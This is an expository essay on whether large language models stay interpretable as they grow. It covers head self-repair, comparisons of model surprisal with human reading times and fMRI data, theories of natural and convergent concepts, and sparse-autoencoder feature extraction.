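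Whole layers can behave this way too. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer of a language model and found that another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages such backups by switching off random parts of a network during training.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested every attention head in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens of text. To avoid measuring noise, the study averaged each head's result over the 2% of tokens where that head mattered most. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, though removing one usually still made a small but noticeable difference.

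Suppose a head adds 2 points to the score of the right word. When a researcher removes it, other heads put back 1.5 points, so the score drops by only 0.5. Judging from the drop alone, the researcher would credit the head with a quarter of its actual effect. One remedy is to remove heads in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the group. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

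Other kinds of redundancy make models even harder to understand. Quanta Magazine reports that some models contain many independent clusters of components that do exactly the same thing. Even when researchers have strong evidence that a model stores a fact in one place, they can sometimes change the fact by editing somewhere else.

GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B are at most a thousandth the size of Mistral Large 4, and both show self-repair, so interaction between parts is already a problem in small models. It is less clear whether the problem gets worse with size. McGrath and colleagues also found that layers were fairly loosely coupled, in that removing one affected only a few of the layers after it. If this is also true of larger networks, researchers may be able to study them in sections, and the work would grow much more slowly than the number of possible combinations of parts.

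### Parts that match no human idea

Schwartz's best evidence comes from particle physics and has little to do with synapses. Physicists want to identify unstable particles called top quarks from the debris they leave behind. Traditionally, they look for something theory predicts, such as signs of a W boson. A neural network that learns from simulated collisions, with no theory built in, does significantly better. Physicists can extract a few simple quantities they recognize from the network, but Schwartz writes that the network always does better than those quantities alone. He thinks the network's power lies in that remaining advantage, which he expects to grow.

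This argument is more serious than the one about cats because it concerns a system that people have tried to explain. But Schwartz gives no figures for the gap. The gap could also arise because the network combines hundreds of ordinary clues, each too weak for a physicist to bother with, in which case the difficulty would be the number of clues. We need experiments to find out whether the features inside language models match human ideas. We can't tell from size, since a small network could contain unrecognizable features and a huge one could contain only familiar ones.

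People can also fail to notice that a model is using an idea they would easily understand. Golubeva describes a model that learned to classify X-ray images from one laboratory but did badly on images from another. It was relying largely on the laboratory's markers at the edges of the images, but it seemed to be reading the X-rays themselves until researchers looked for the markers.

Golubeva also rejects the comparison with cats. She argues that people should expect machines to explain themselves because people build them and can engineer them to do so. This is a sensible reason to try to build such machines, but it is weak as a prediction if AI is grown more than designed, as Pachocki writes.

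### Understanding a city without knowing its residents

People understand many things they could never inspect piece by piece. A planner can explain why the roads fill at 8 a.m. without knowing why any particular driver left home, and a doctor can explain a fever without tracking individual cells. Perhaps people could understand a model with a trillion parameters in the same way, through a few hundred statements about what its larger components do.

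Self-repair is less of a problem for an account like this. Removing the Name Movers undermines the claim that those three heads supply "Mary", but it does much less harm to the claim that the network finds the name of the person who isn't giving the drink and copies it, because that can remain true whichever heads do the copying. The loose coupling that McGrath and colleagues found also helps, because a coarse account needs sections that a person can describe without constantly referring to the others.

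Coarse accounts predict what usually happens well. They work when individual differences average out, as with commuters, or when something corrects them, as when the body regulates its temperature. But they can't rule out rare exceptions. For example, a planner who predicts the traffic correctly every morning can't tell whether one of the drivers is going to rob a bank.

The rare exceptions in a language model's behavior may matter most. Suppose a coarse account correctly predicts what a model will do in 99.99% of cases. If the model handles a billion requests a day, the account is wrong 100,000 times a day, and it doesn't show which times. Testing has a similar limit. Passing 10,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, that a model's failure rate is below about 0.03%, which still allows about 300,000 failures in a billion requests.

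Even that bound holds only if the tests resemble the cases the model will be used on. In the X-ray example, "this model recognizes disease in X-rays" roughly but accurately described the model's performance in the first laboratory. The description failed in the second because it left out why the model had performed well. Golubeva concludes that without such reasons, people can use a model only where they can check its answers or are willing to take a risk.

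Researchers can use the approach in Schwartz's top quark example to measure how much a coarse account of a network leaves out. They turn the account into a working program and compare its score with the network's on the same task. If the scores are equal, the account has captured most of what matters for that task. A much higher score for the network means that part of its ability is still unexplained. When a model outperforms people, the unexplained part may include what they most wanted to learn from it.

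People also have time to learn about cities and organisms. A doctor's knowledge comes from many generations of patients whose bodies work in much the same way. By contrast, three weeks of extra reinforcement learning raised Mistral Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, from 28% to 41%, while its size stayed at a trillion parameters. Anyone with a coarse account of the earlier version would have had to check how much of that account was still true.

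When people need a guarantee, they can often get one by restricting what the model can do. A model without access to a bank account can't empty it, whatever the model's features represent. This gets harder as people give models more to do, because an agent that pays bills needs access to the account.

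## Do larger models predict text more like people do, or less?

As models get better at predicting human text, their predictions could keep moving closer to readers' expectations or, as the drug trial suggested, start to move away. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have compared models with readers for about twenty years, mostly to learn about the readers. They can't observe a reader's expectations directly, so they measure how long the reader spends on each word.

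### Surprisal and reading time

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave it:

surprisal = −log₂ *p*(word | the words before it)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" had a probability of 0.44, or 1.18 bits of surprisal, and "the" had a probability of 0.77, or 0.38 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal, so for these two words it is 2^0.78, which is again 1.72.

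If readers constantly predict what is coming, they should take longer to read words with higher surprisal, because an unexpected word forces them to revise their interpretation. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, cite an analysis of more than 2.2 million data points in which reading time rose linearly with surprisal. Each halving of a word's probability therefore slows a reader by about the same amount, whether the drop is from 1/2 to 1/4 or from 1/64 to 1/128.

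To compare a model with readers, researchers first predict reading times from simple properties such as a word's length and position in the sentence. Then they add the model's surprisal and see how much the prediction improves. A bigger improvement means the model's surprisal more closely matches how hard readers find each word to predict.

### Larger models fit readers worse

For a long time, models that predicted text better also fitted human reading times better. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (2020) found this to be generally true of more than two dozen models. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found the opposite trend in 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories one word at a time, and from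 10 people whose eye movements were tracked as they read 67 newspaper editorials. In every family, each larger model fitted the reading times worse than the one before.

The larger models predicted nouns, adjectives and especially names too well to match human reading times. After "Elvis", a model can predict "Presley" with great confidence. But people take longer to read names than ordinary nouns, perhaps because a name brings many associations to mind. On the words that drove the trend, the largest model's surprisal was typically more than 2 bits below the smallest's, which means it gave those words over four times the probability that the smallest model did.

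Word frequency seems to explain much of larger models' disadvantage in predicting human reading times. It strongly affects surprisal, and *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) gives an example. GPT-2 assigns a surprisal of about 49 bits to the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" and about 55 to the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired", because its words are rarer. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) divided the words in four reading datasets into fifths by frequency. In all four, the disadvantage of larger models was greatest for the rarest fifth.

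The researchers also examined eight Pythia models at several points in training. Until about two billion tokens, models of every size made similar predictions, which fit people's reading times better as the models learned rarer words. After that, the larger models kept getting better at predicting rare words, but their fit to reading times got worse. When the researchers hid all but the last few dozen tokens of the text, the larger models lost more of their accuracy on rare words than the smaller ones did, so part of their advantage came from words further back in the text. The rest came from stronger associations between neighboring words.

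*Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models of contemporary size best predict human reading times after about two billion training tokens, or about two lifetimes of reading. DeepSeek's largest model trained on more than 16,000 times as much, so if the pattern continues, current models are far past the point where they most resemble readers.

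Some of the reading data come from published texts, including an Agatha Christie novel, so the models might have memorized them. But *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) reports that research from 2025 found the same trend in models trained on text that researchers had filtered to exclude the test material. The trend therefore looks real, which counts against the idea that a model becomes steadily more humanlike as it gets better at predicting human text.

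### The eyes don't wait

Reading times may not measure everything a reader expects. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, argue that reading times mostly reflect very simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. Using collections of up to trillions of tokens, they found that counts of single words and word pairs correlated with reading times better than counts of longer sequences did. They then followed three families of models through training. The closer a model's surprisals were to those based on word pairs or triples, the better they generally matched reading times. For the Pythia models and one set of readers, the correlation between how closely surprisals resembled these simpler ones and how well they matched reading times was as high as 0.993.

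They suggest that timing explains this. A reader's eyes usually leave a word in under 250 milliseconds, and the brain has to start preparing that movement more than 100 milliseconds earlier. But a brain response called the N400, which many researchers take to reflect the retrieval of a word's meaning, occurs 300 to 500 milliseconds after the reader first sees the word. The eyes are often preparing to leave one word while the brain is still working on the one before. If this explanation is right, large models fit badly partly because they use context that the brain hasn't finished processing when the eyes move on.

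The opposite holds for the N400, a brain response to meaning. *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2026) compared Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters with N400 recordings from nine studies and reading times from four datasets. After the first two billion training tokens, larger models and models with more training fitted the N400 better but reading times worse. The paper also found that models mostly learn simple next-word prediction in those first two billion tokens, and then get better at producing text that makes sense.

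Another possibility is that the resemblance to readers survives inside larger models but disappears by the final layer. Researchers can get predictions from an intermediate layer by converting its activations directly into word probabilities. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) did this for 21 models of up to 66 billion parameters. Predictions from the inner layers of larger models fitted human data at least as well as predictions from smaller models. For one set of stories, the second fifth of the layers improved predictions of reading times more than three times as much as the last fifth. The last fifth did best on a slower task, in which people chose which of two words continued the same stories.

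This explanation is attractive, but it favors large models somewhat. As Riccio and Maturo point out, Kuribayashi and colleagues picked the best layer for each dataset and tested it on the same data. A model with 64 layers has more chances to fit well by luck than one with 6.

Riccio and Maturo avoid that choice by measuring where in the network each prediction forms. Suppose a network has four layers, and the surprisal of one word goes from 10 bits to 4 after the first layer, to 3 after the second, and then stays there. Another word also ends at 3 bits, but it stays at 10 after the first layer, falls to 9 after the second, stays at 9 after the third and drops to 3 after the last. A word's "resolution depth" is the average position of the layers, weighted by how much the surprisal changes at each. It is 0.16 for the first word and 0.80 for the second, on a scale from 0 to 1.

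Across eight sets of reading data and ten models, people read words that a model resolved late in its processing more slowly than equally surprising words that it resolved early. The effect was small and varied between datasets. It was about a third as useful for predicting reading times as the model's overall uncertainty about the next word. The largest model tested had 6.9 billion parameters. Still, the final probability leaves out something about a model's processing that is related to human reading effort.

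### Larger models and brain scans

Brain imaging used to provide the strongest evidence that larger models are more humanlike. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) used recordings of three people who had each listened to 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner. The scanner measured blood oxygen, which rises where the brain is active. The researchers gave the same stories to language models and fitted a weighted sum of the models' activations at each word to the response at each point in the brain. They then tested the weights on stories they had left out of the fitting.

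Predictions of brain responses improved by about 15% between a model with 125 million parameters and one with 30 billion. Across all six sizes in the same model family, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 4.4%. The improvement stopped beyond 30 billion parameters, which Antonello and colleagues attribute to a shortage of recordings. They had about 33,000 measurements at each point in the brain, and they entered each activation at four time delays to allow for the slow flow of blood. The 30-billion-parameter model has 7,168 activations per layer, so the regression fitted 28,672 weights. The 66-billion-parameter model has 9,216 activations per layer, which makes 36,864 weights, more than the number of measurements.

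Larger models also give the regression more numbers to choose from, which can improve its predictions even if the numbers have little to do with language. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, tested this with untrained networks. On four of five datasets, larger untrained networks also predicted human data better. They then subtracted each untrained network's score from its trained version's score. This gain from training shrank as the models grew, significantly so in 14 of 20 comparisons, and fell to about zero on three of the five datasets. The researchers also cite 2025 research that used the same number of units from every model and found that size made no difference.

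These results remove much of the reason to think that larger models process language more like brains do. They don't quite refute Antonello and colleagues, because Lin and colleagues used different recordings. Larger models might still have an advantage after the same subtraction with 20 hours of recordings per listener.

Larger models can match brain scans better when researchers use the models' activations, but worse when they use surprisal. In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin and Schuler (2025) found that surprisal from larger models fitted two sets of brain scans worse, just as with reading times.

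A large model may contain much of what a reader's brain responds to and still predict words quite differently from a reader. This is possible because surprisal is a single number that combines all the information the model uses to predict a word, whereas a regression on activations can pick out the parts that resemble human processing. Suppose one group of activations encodes that "Presley" is a rare word and another that it nearly always follows "Elvis". A regression fitted to human data can give the first group a large weight and the second none. The model's surprisal reflects both, because both help it predict the text.

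### When people guess the next token

*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) compared people with language models on two tasks. In one, people guessed the next token of a text. In the other, they judged how likely one candidate token was compared with another, and the researchers estimated a perplexity from their answers. People did worse on both tasks than even the smaller versions of GPT-3. Models have become much better at prediction since then, so the gap has probably grown.

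The contests put people at a disadvantage, since few of them have practiced assigning probabilities to pieces of words. Still, a person and a model that gave every token the same probability would have the same perplexity, so a model with a lower perplexity than people can achieve must give different probabilities to at least some tokens.

The model may still have learned much the same concepts as people and use them better. To find out, researchers have to compare something other than word probabilities.

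### Robins, penguins and compression

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared how models and people group things. It used data from psychology experiments in the 1970s, in which people had sorted items into categories such as birds and furniture and rated how typical each item was. Most people, for example, consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues grouped the same words by how similar a model's internal representations of them were, then compared these groups with the human categories.

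The models' broad categories matched human ones well above chance, but the models captured typicality much less accurately. A model might group robins and penguins together, as people do, without treating the robin as the better example of a bird. Model size did not reliably predict agreement with people. BERT, an older model with a few hundred million parameters at most, matched human categories better than some far larger models that generate text.

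They also measured how efficiently each set of categories compressed the items. Their score adds two costs:

cost = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is how much information the categories preserve about which item is which, and distortion is how much the items in a category differ from one another. The measure adds the two, with distortion multiplied by a weight, β. Putting every item in one category makes complexity low and distortion high, and giving each item its own category does the reverse. The models' groupings had a lower total than people's. Shani and colleagues suggest that models tend toward compact statistical summaries, while people keep distinctions that look wasteful by this measure but are useful for acting, explaining and handling new situations.

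This may be partly an effect of the method, because the comparison used representations of single words outside any sentence. A model's later layers might separate a robin from a penguin when the context requires it. But the results suggest that people and models can use the word "bird" for mostly the same animals while organizing the category differently. Someone who assumes that a model's idea of a bird works like their own could therefore be wrong about unusual birds, even if they are right about most.

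### Predicting like a person and being understandable

A model that predicts like a person may still be hard to understand. GPT-2 small fitted reading times best among the GPT-2 models, but when researchers remove some of its attention heads, others partly compensate. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) discuss a similar objection from critics of language models as models of the mind, who argue that a system can match human behavior without using the same procedure as people. Futrell and Mahowald answer that models can still suggest procedures that researchers should look for in people. A match therefore gives researchers a reason to examine the procedures in both, but they still have to do so to find out whether the procedures are the same.

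A model that predicts text differently from people can still be understandable. A table of word-pair counts predicts reading times quite well and is easy to inspect, though it isn't a mind. A large model's confidence in "Presley" is far from what readers' eye movements suggest, but the reason for it is easy to see. Many of the larger models' other advantages may be just as easy to explain, if they come from clues two pages earlier that a reader has forgotten.

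A more direct test would be to show readers what the model relied on and ask them to predict the word again. If they then expected the word, the model would have used something people can follow, even though they hadn't thought of it. If the word still surprised them, researchers would have to find out whether the explanation was incomplete or the model had learned a pattern that people can't easily use.

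## Are the concepts inside larger models ones that people have?

Comparing predictions can't show whether a model uses the same concepts as people, so researchers have to look at the model's activations. Years before anyone could do this in a large language model, some researchers had firm, conflicting expectations about what they would find.

### Concepts that the world favors

An engineer can predict how hard a gas will push on a piston from its temperature, pressure and volume, without knowing the position and speed of every molecule. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes that most of the physical world is similar, in that only a small summary of a system matters far away from it. He also proposes that these summaries are the concepts people typically use, and that a wide variety of minds would learn roughly the same ones.

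If he is right, a network should learn about trees and temperatures whether it trains on essays or photographs. That would give the human-text argument a second source of support. Concepts that are useful for almost any task would probably survive reinforcement learning, even if the model's English changed.

But even if most systems have small summaries, there might be more than one good set of them, so people may have learned one set and a network another. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's program, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from his mathematical account of what an abstraction is. It formally proves several of the mathematical results but criticizes the program's progress and methods.

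Rohin Shah guessed in the Alignment Newsletter that AI systems would become more interpretable as they started to use human concepts. He thought that sufficiently intelligent systems would eventually find better concepts that are alien to people, but that a system "10x more intelligent than us" (he didn't say how to measure this) would probably still use understandable ones.

One reader objected that this places concepts on a line, with cruder ones below the human ones and better ones above, so that every improving system has to pass through the human ones. If concepts can vary in many ways at once, a system can become as good as people at predicting the world without developing similar concepts. The reader also thought a system would be hard to understand as a whole even if a third of its concepts were human, with another third cruder and the rest better.

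Others in the discussion answered that the world limits which concepts a system is likely to form. Trees have so many properties in common that even alien visitors would notice them as a group. Betrayal is a harder case, because it depends on how human minds work, but a system that deals with people would probably need that concept too. This reply is stronger for language models than for most systems, since predicting what people write takes up most of their training. Still, people lacked the concept of entropy for most of their history, although it would have been useful. There could be many other useful concepts that people have never formed, and nobody has a way to count them.

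### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the inside of neural networks, had a more detailed forecast, expressed as a graph. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), but warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views.

On this curve, the simplest models are easy to interpret, since anyone can read the coefficients of a linear regression. Somewhat stronger models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become crisper and interpretability rises. Interpretability begins to fall again around human level, as models start to use concepts that are just as crisp but alien to people.

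The evidence for the rise in interpretability came from image recognition. Olah had found that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker network. But InceptionV1 has roughly a tenth as many parameters, so the example connects interpretability with skill, not size. The final fall was a hypothesis, and the post gives no data for it.

A single curve also assumes that all of a model's concepts change together, but *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay that uses Olah's graph, argues that they won't. A weak system may recognize dogs by confused cues and a better one by the features people use. There may be no better way to recognize a dog, so the concept should stay familiar however capable the system becomes. Theoretical concepts are more likely to change. People have kept the ancient Greeks' idea of a dog but replaced most of their ideas about physics, and a more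 capable system would probably replace more of our physics concepts. The essay argues that concepts invented for a particular purpose, such as "pawn" in chess, are also likely to be replaced. On this view, a model might be easy to understand when it deals with furniture and hard to understand when it deals with physics research, where people may need explanations more.

### Human concepts for predicting humans

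In *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, the AI researcher Leo Gao gives a reason to be careful even when a model clearly has a human concept. He considers a model that has to predict what people will say about trees. Because people can mistake a convincing fake for a tree, the model needs to learn what people *take* for a tree, mistakes included. To predict whether something will grow leaves in spring, the model needs to determine whether it really is a tree, and may do so in a way no botanist would recognize.

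Gao imagines a superhuman model in which most of the network uses its own concepts to make the best possible guess about the world, while a separate part uses human concepts to predict humans. He expects the two sets of concepts to differ more as models become more capable. Much of his remaining optimism comes from the possibility that some abstractions are universal, which would make it easy to translate between the two sets.

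In such a model, researchers who searched for a "tree" feature would find one. It would respond to the right texts, and changing it would change what the model writes about trees. But researchers would learn little from it about how the model decides whether a particular tree is about to fall on a house. This possibility weakens the third step of the human-text argument, which is that a model that has learned human concepts will use them for its own work.

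Gao also points out that the tokens a language model takes as input are odd. "Tree" is four different tokens, depending on capitalization and whether a space comes before it, and all of the word's meanings share those four. A network that predicts text well has to handle such quirks somewhere, and people have no concepts for them because they never needed any.

### Do separate networks learn the same concepts?

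If the world favors certain concepts, networks trained separately should resemble each other, and more so as they improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that networks trained on different data for different purposes are indeed converging on one statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

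They tested this with a measure called mutual nearest neighbors. It takes *n* photographs with captions, gives the photographs to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and finds the *k* items that each model represents most similarly to a given item. Suppose that for a photograph of a lighthouse and *k* = 3, the vision model's neighbors are a harbor, a beach and a castle, while the language model's are a harbor, a beach and a ship. They share two of three, which scores 0.67. The overall score is the average across all items:

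score = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*A*<sub>*i*</sub> ∩ *B*<sub>*i*</sub>| / *k*

where *A*<sub>*i*</sub> and *B*<sub>*i*</sub> are the two models' sets of neighbors for item *i*. The measure never compares activations directly, so it works even if the two networks have different numbers of units.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more each item's nearest neighbors in that model overlapped with those in vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. With 1,024 items and *k* = 10, the models shared an average of 1.6 neighbors out of 10, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

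Huh and colleagues offered three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. First, fewer representations work for a model that must do many tasks than for one that does a few. Second, a larger model is more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if one exists. Third, networks tend toward simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size. The third reason counts against the fear that a larger model will fill its extra parameters with thousands of small adjustments that nobody can summarize.

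Huh and colleagues' most direct evidence about people concerns color. In language models trained only on text, the distances between color words closely match how similar the colors look to people, and earlier research found that the match improved with scale. But Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make models humanlike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also limit their argument to systems trained for many tasks, since a specialized system may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

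### What survived the tests

In 2026, several groups examined these results, and much of the apparent convergence turned out to depend on how researchers had measured it.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger models get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One is width, the number of activations in a layer. Some popular measures give a positive score even to two sets of random numbers, and the score rises as the sets become wider relative to the number of items. The other is depth, which also complicated the comparisons with reading times. Researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, and a high best score is more likely to occur by chance when there are more pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have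 2,304.

To correct for both, they shuffled the items so that captions no longer belonged to their photographs, searched all the layers again for the best match, and repeated this many times. They then found the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded and rescaled the real one:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

with anything below the threshold set to zero. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For one common measure, which compares all the similarities between items at once, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbors it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models come to agree on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement of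 the items or the distances between them.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues argue that the important difference is between relations and distances, whatever the scale. They linked all the items in each model's representation with the shortest possible set of connections and counted how many connections two models shared. More capable models shared more, even though this measure covers the whole collection and not just small neighborhoods. The researchers then gave less credit for a shared connection if its length differed between the two models. A connection whose length differed by 10% kept about 91% of the credit on their most tolerant setting and less than 0.01% on a setting a hundred times stricter. As they tightened the requirement, the advantage of more capable models gradually disappeared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026)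 notes the same gap in the original argument for the hypothesis, because the theory implies that models will agree on distances but the main measure only checks which items are neighbors.

A more damaging result is that the score drops when models are compared on more items. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 photographs to 15 million items, and the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Among 1,024 photographs, the one nearest to a sports car may be any other car, because there is nothing closer. With millions of items, the vision model's nearest match tends to be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so collection size can't explain the whole drop.

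When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbors to 1% of the collection, agreement between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. But 1% of 15 million items is 150,000 neighbors, a group closer to "vehicles" than to a particular car. They also tested 55 language models and found that agreement mostly stopped improving as the language models got stronger. The more recent models no longer followed the original trend when ranked by reasoning tests, although the trend partly continued when models were ranked by how well they predict text.

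The robin and penguin results roughly fit this pattern, with models matching people's broad categories much better than their sense of which members are typical. Coarse categories do seem to reflect the structure of the world, and people, vision models and language models all find many of them. The evidence for a single natural way of organizing the details is much weaker.

### Agreeing with each other and agreeing with people

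Language models agree closely with one another. Koepke and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 among six language models from different families in how they order items within a category, which is where vision and language models differ. The reason could be that these language models have much the same design and learned from much the same text. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) provides some evidence that design plays a role. On a standard measure of similarity, language models with random parameters scored 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Among trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and did not extend to the computation that leads to an answer. It was also strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

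Two models can therefore represent a question in much the same way but answer it by different methods. This makes similar representations weak evidence that two models reason alike, and even weaker evidence that a model and a person do.

Comparisons with people give mixed results. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) argues that predicting text is enough for a network to form concepts that keep their relations to each other but drop the details of the wording. This supports the second step of the human-text argument. But Huh and colleagues had already wondered how a picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech, and models and people differ most on abstract ideas like this one.

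*The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties that people and 21 language models associate with words. For abstract words, the best models' answers correlated with people's at about 0.37, while different groups of people agreed with each other at about 0.92. For concrete words, the models' correlations with people were between 0.36 and 0.53. Agreement didn't rise steadily with parameter count, and some small models did better than much larger ones. The models' answers also correlated much more with each other than with people's.

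Over the range of models tested, agreement with people on abstract words neither rises nor falls clearly with size, so the results don't follow Olah's curve. However, the study measured what models associate with words, and a model could describe "justice" in an unusual way while still using something close to the human concept to decide a case. To find out whether it does, researchers need to look at the parts of the network that are active during the decision.

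### How researchers extract features

The obvious parts of a network to examine are its individual neurons, the units that make up its layers. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation of what activates each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, some of the explanations were intriguing and others were gibberish.

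A neuron whose explanation is gibberish may be mixing several familiar concepts rather than representing an alien one. One neuron in an image model responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually attribute this mixing to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across them. With two neurons, "dog" might be 0.5 on the first and 0 on the second, and "apple" 1 and 0.5. This works as long as the network rarely uses many of these concepts at once, because their patterns would interfere.

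Superposition makes neuron explanations a poor way to compare models of different sizes. If GPT-4 explained the neurons of a larger model less well, the larger model might have stranger concepts, or each of its neurons might represent a larger number of ordinary concepts. GPT-4's ability to explain neurons could also affect the result.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo the packing. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a paper from Anthropic whose authors include Olah, applied one to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They first recorded the layer's activations, a list of numbers **x**, for a great many tokens. The autoencoder turns each list into a much longer list of feature strengths. For feature *i*, it multiplies the activations by a set of learned weights, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero:

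*f*<sub>*i*</sub> = max(0, **v**<sub>*i*</sub> · **x** + *c*<sub>*i*</sub>)

It then tries to rebuild the original activations from these strengths. Each feature has a direction **w**<sub>*i*</sub>, which is also a list of numbers, and the reconstruction adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

**x̂** = **b** + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub> **w**<sub>*i*</sub>

Training adjusts all the weights and constants to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

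loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub> ‖**w**<sub>*i*</sub>‖

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the use of features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could represent every token with thousands of features that no one can interpret.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are 3 and 4 whenever the text mentions a certain bridge, and λ is 0.1. The autoencoder can rebuild them exactly from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. It can also rebuild them from the single direction (0.6, 0.8), with a strength of 5, for a penalty of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Because the second penalty is smaller, training will give the bridge its own direction if the bridge comes up often enough.

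The sparsity penalty also distorts the result. If a concept has a direction of length 1 that overlaps with no others, and is present with strength *s*, the loss is smallest when the autoencoder reports a strength of *f* = *s* − λ/2. An ideal autoencoder of this kind therefore understates every strength and ignores any concept weaker than λ/2. A computation that depends on hundreds of very weak signals could be missing from the list of features even if it mattered to the answer.

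Templeton and colleagues found features for famous people, cities and errors in computer code. Many respond to the same idea in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder used to find them was trained only on activations from text. In an earlier experiment on a tiny model with 512 neurons, researchers found a feature for God that raised the probability of "bless", "forbid" and "-zilla" as the next token. The neuron that contributed most to this feature responded mainly to foreign text with accented letters, so nobody would have found the feature by looking at that neuron. When researchers compared two such models trained on the same text, the median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72.

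These successes count against the view that networks contain only alien concepts, but they don't show how the number of human concepts changes as models grow. Templeton and colleagues studied one model, whose size they didn't publish. They varied the size of the autoencoder, not the size of the model. In the experiment on the tiny model, an autoencoder with 512 features had one feature for the word "the" in mathematical writing, and an autoencoder with 16,384 had separate features for "the" in machine learning, complex analysis and topology. The language model was the same each time, so the number of features depends partly on the autoencoder's size, which the researchers choose.

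### What the labels leave out

People label the features they recognize, so a list of labeled features will make a model's concepts look human whatever else the network contains. It is more important to measure how much of the model's computation those features account for.

Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. All three explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations and used fewer than 300 features for a typical token. The unexplained variance, up to 35%, might be noise, familiar concepts too rare or weak to get their own features, or something people would not recognize.

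Many of the features were also dead, meaning that none of 10 million sample tokens activated them. About 2% were dead in the smallest autoencoder, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, leaving roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million features in use. Labeling only the 11.7 million would take about 100 working years instead of 280. But some "dead" features may only be rare. A feature that responds to something that comes up once in 20 million tokens would, more likely than not, never activate in a sample of 10 million.

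Even a good label may fit a feature only part of the time. Templeton and colleagues illustrate features with the texts that activate them most strongly, and they acknowledge that they chose their introductory examples, including a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for being easy to interpret. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that by Anthropic's own scoring, the median text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. The label fits only the strongest activations, which the post estimates from a graph to be less than a tenth of the total.

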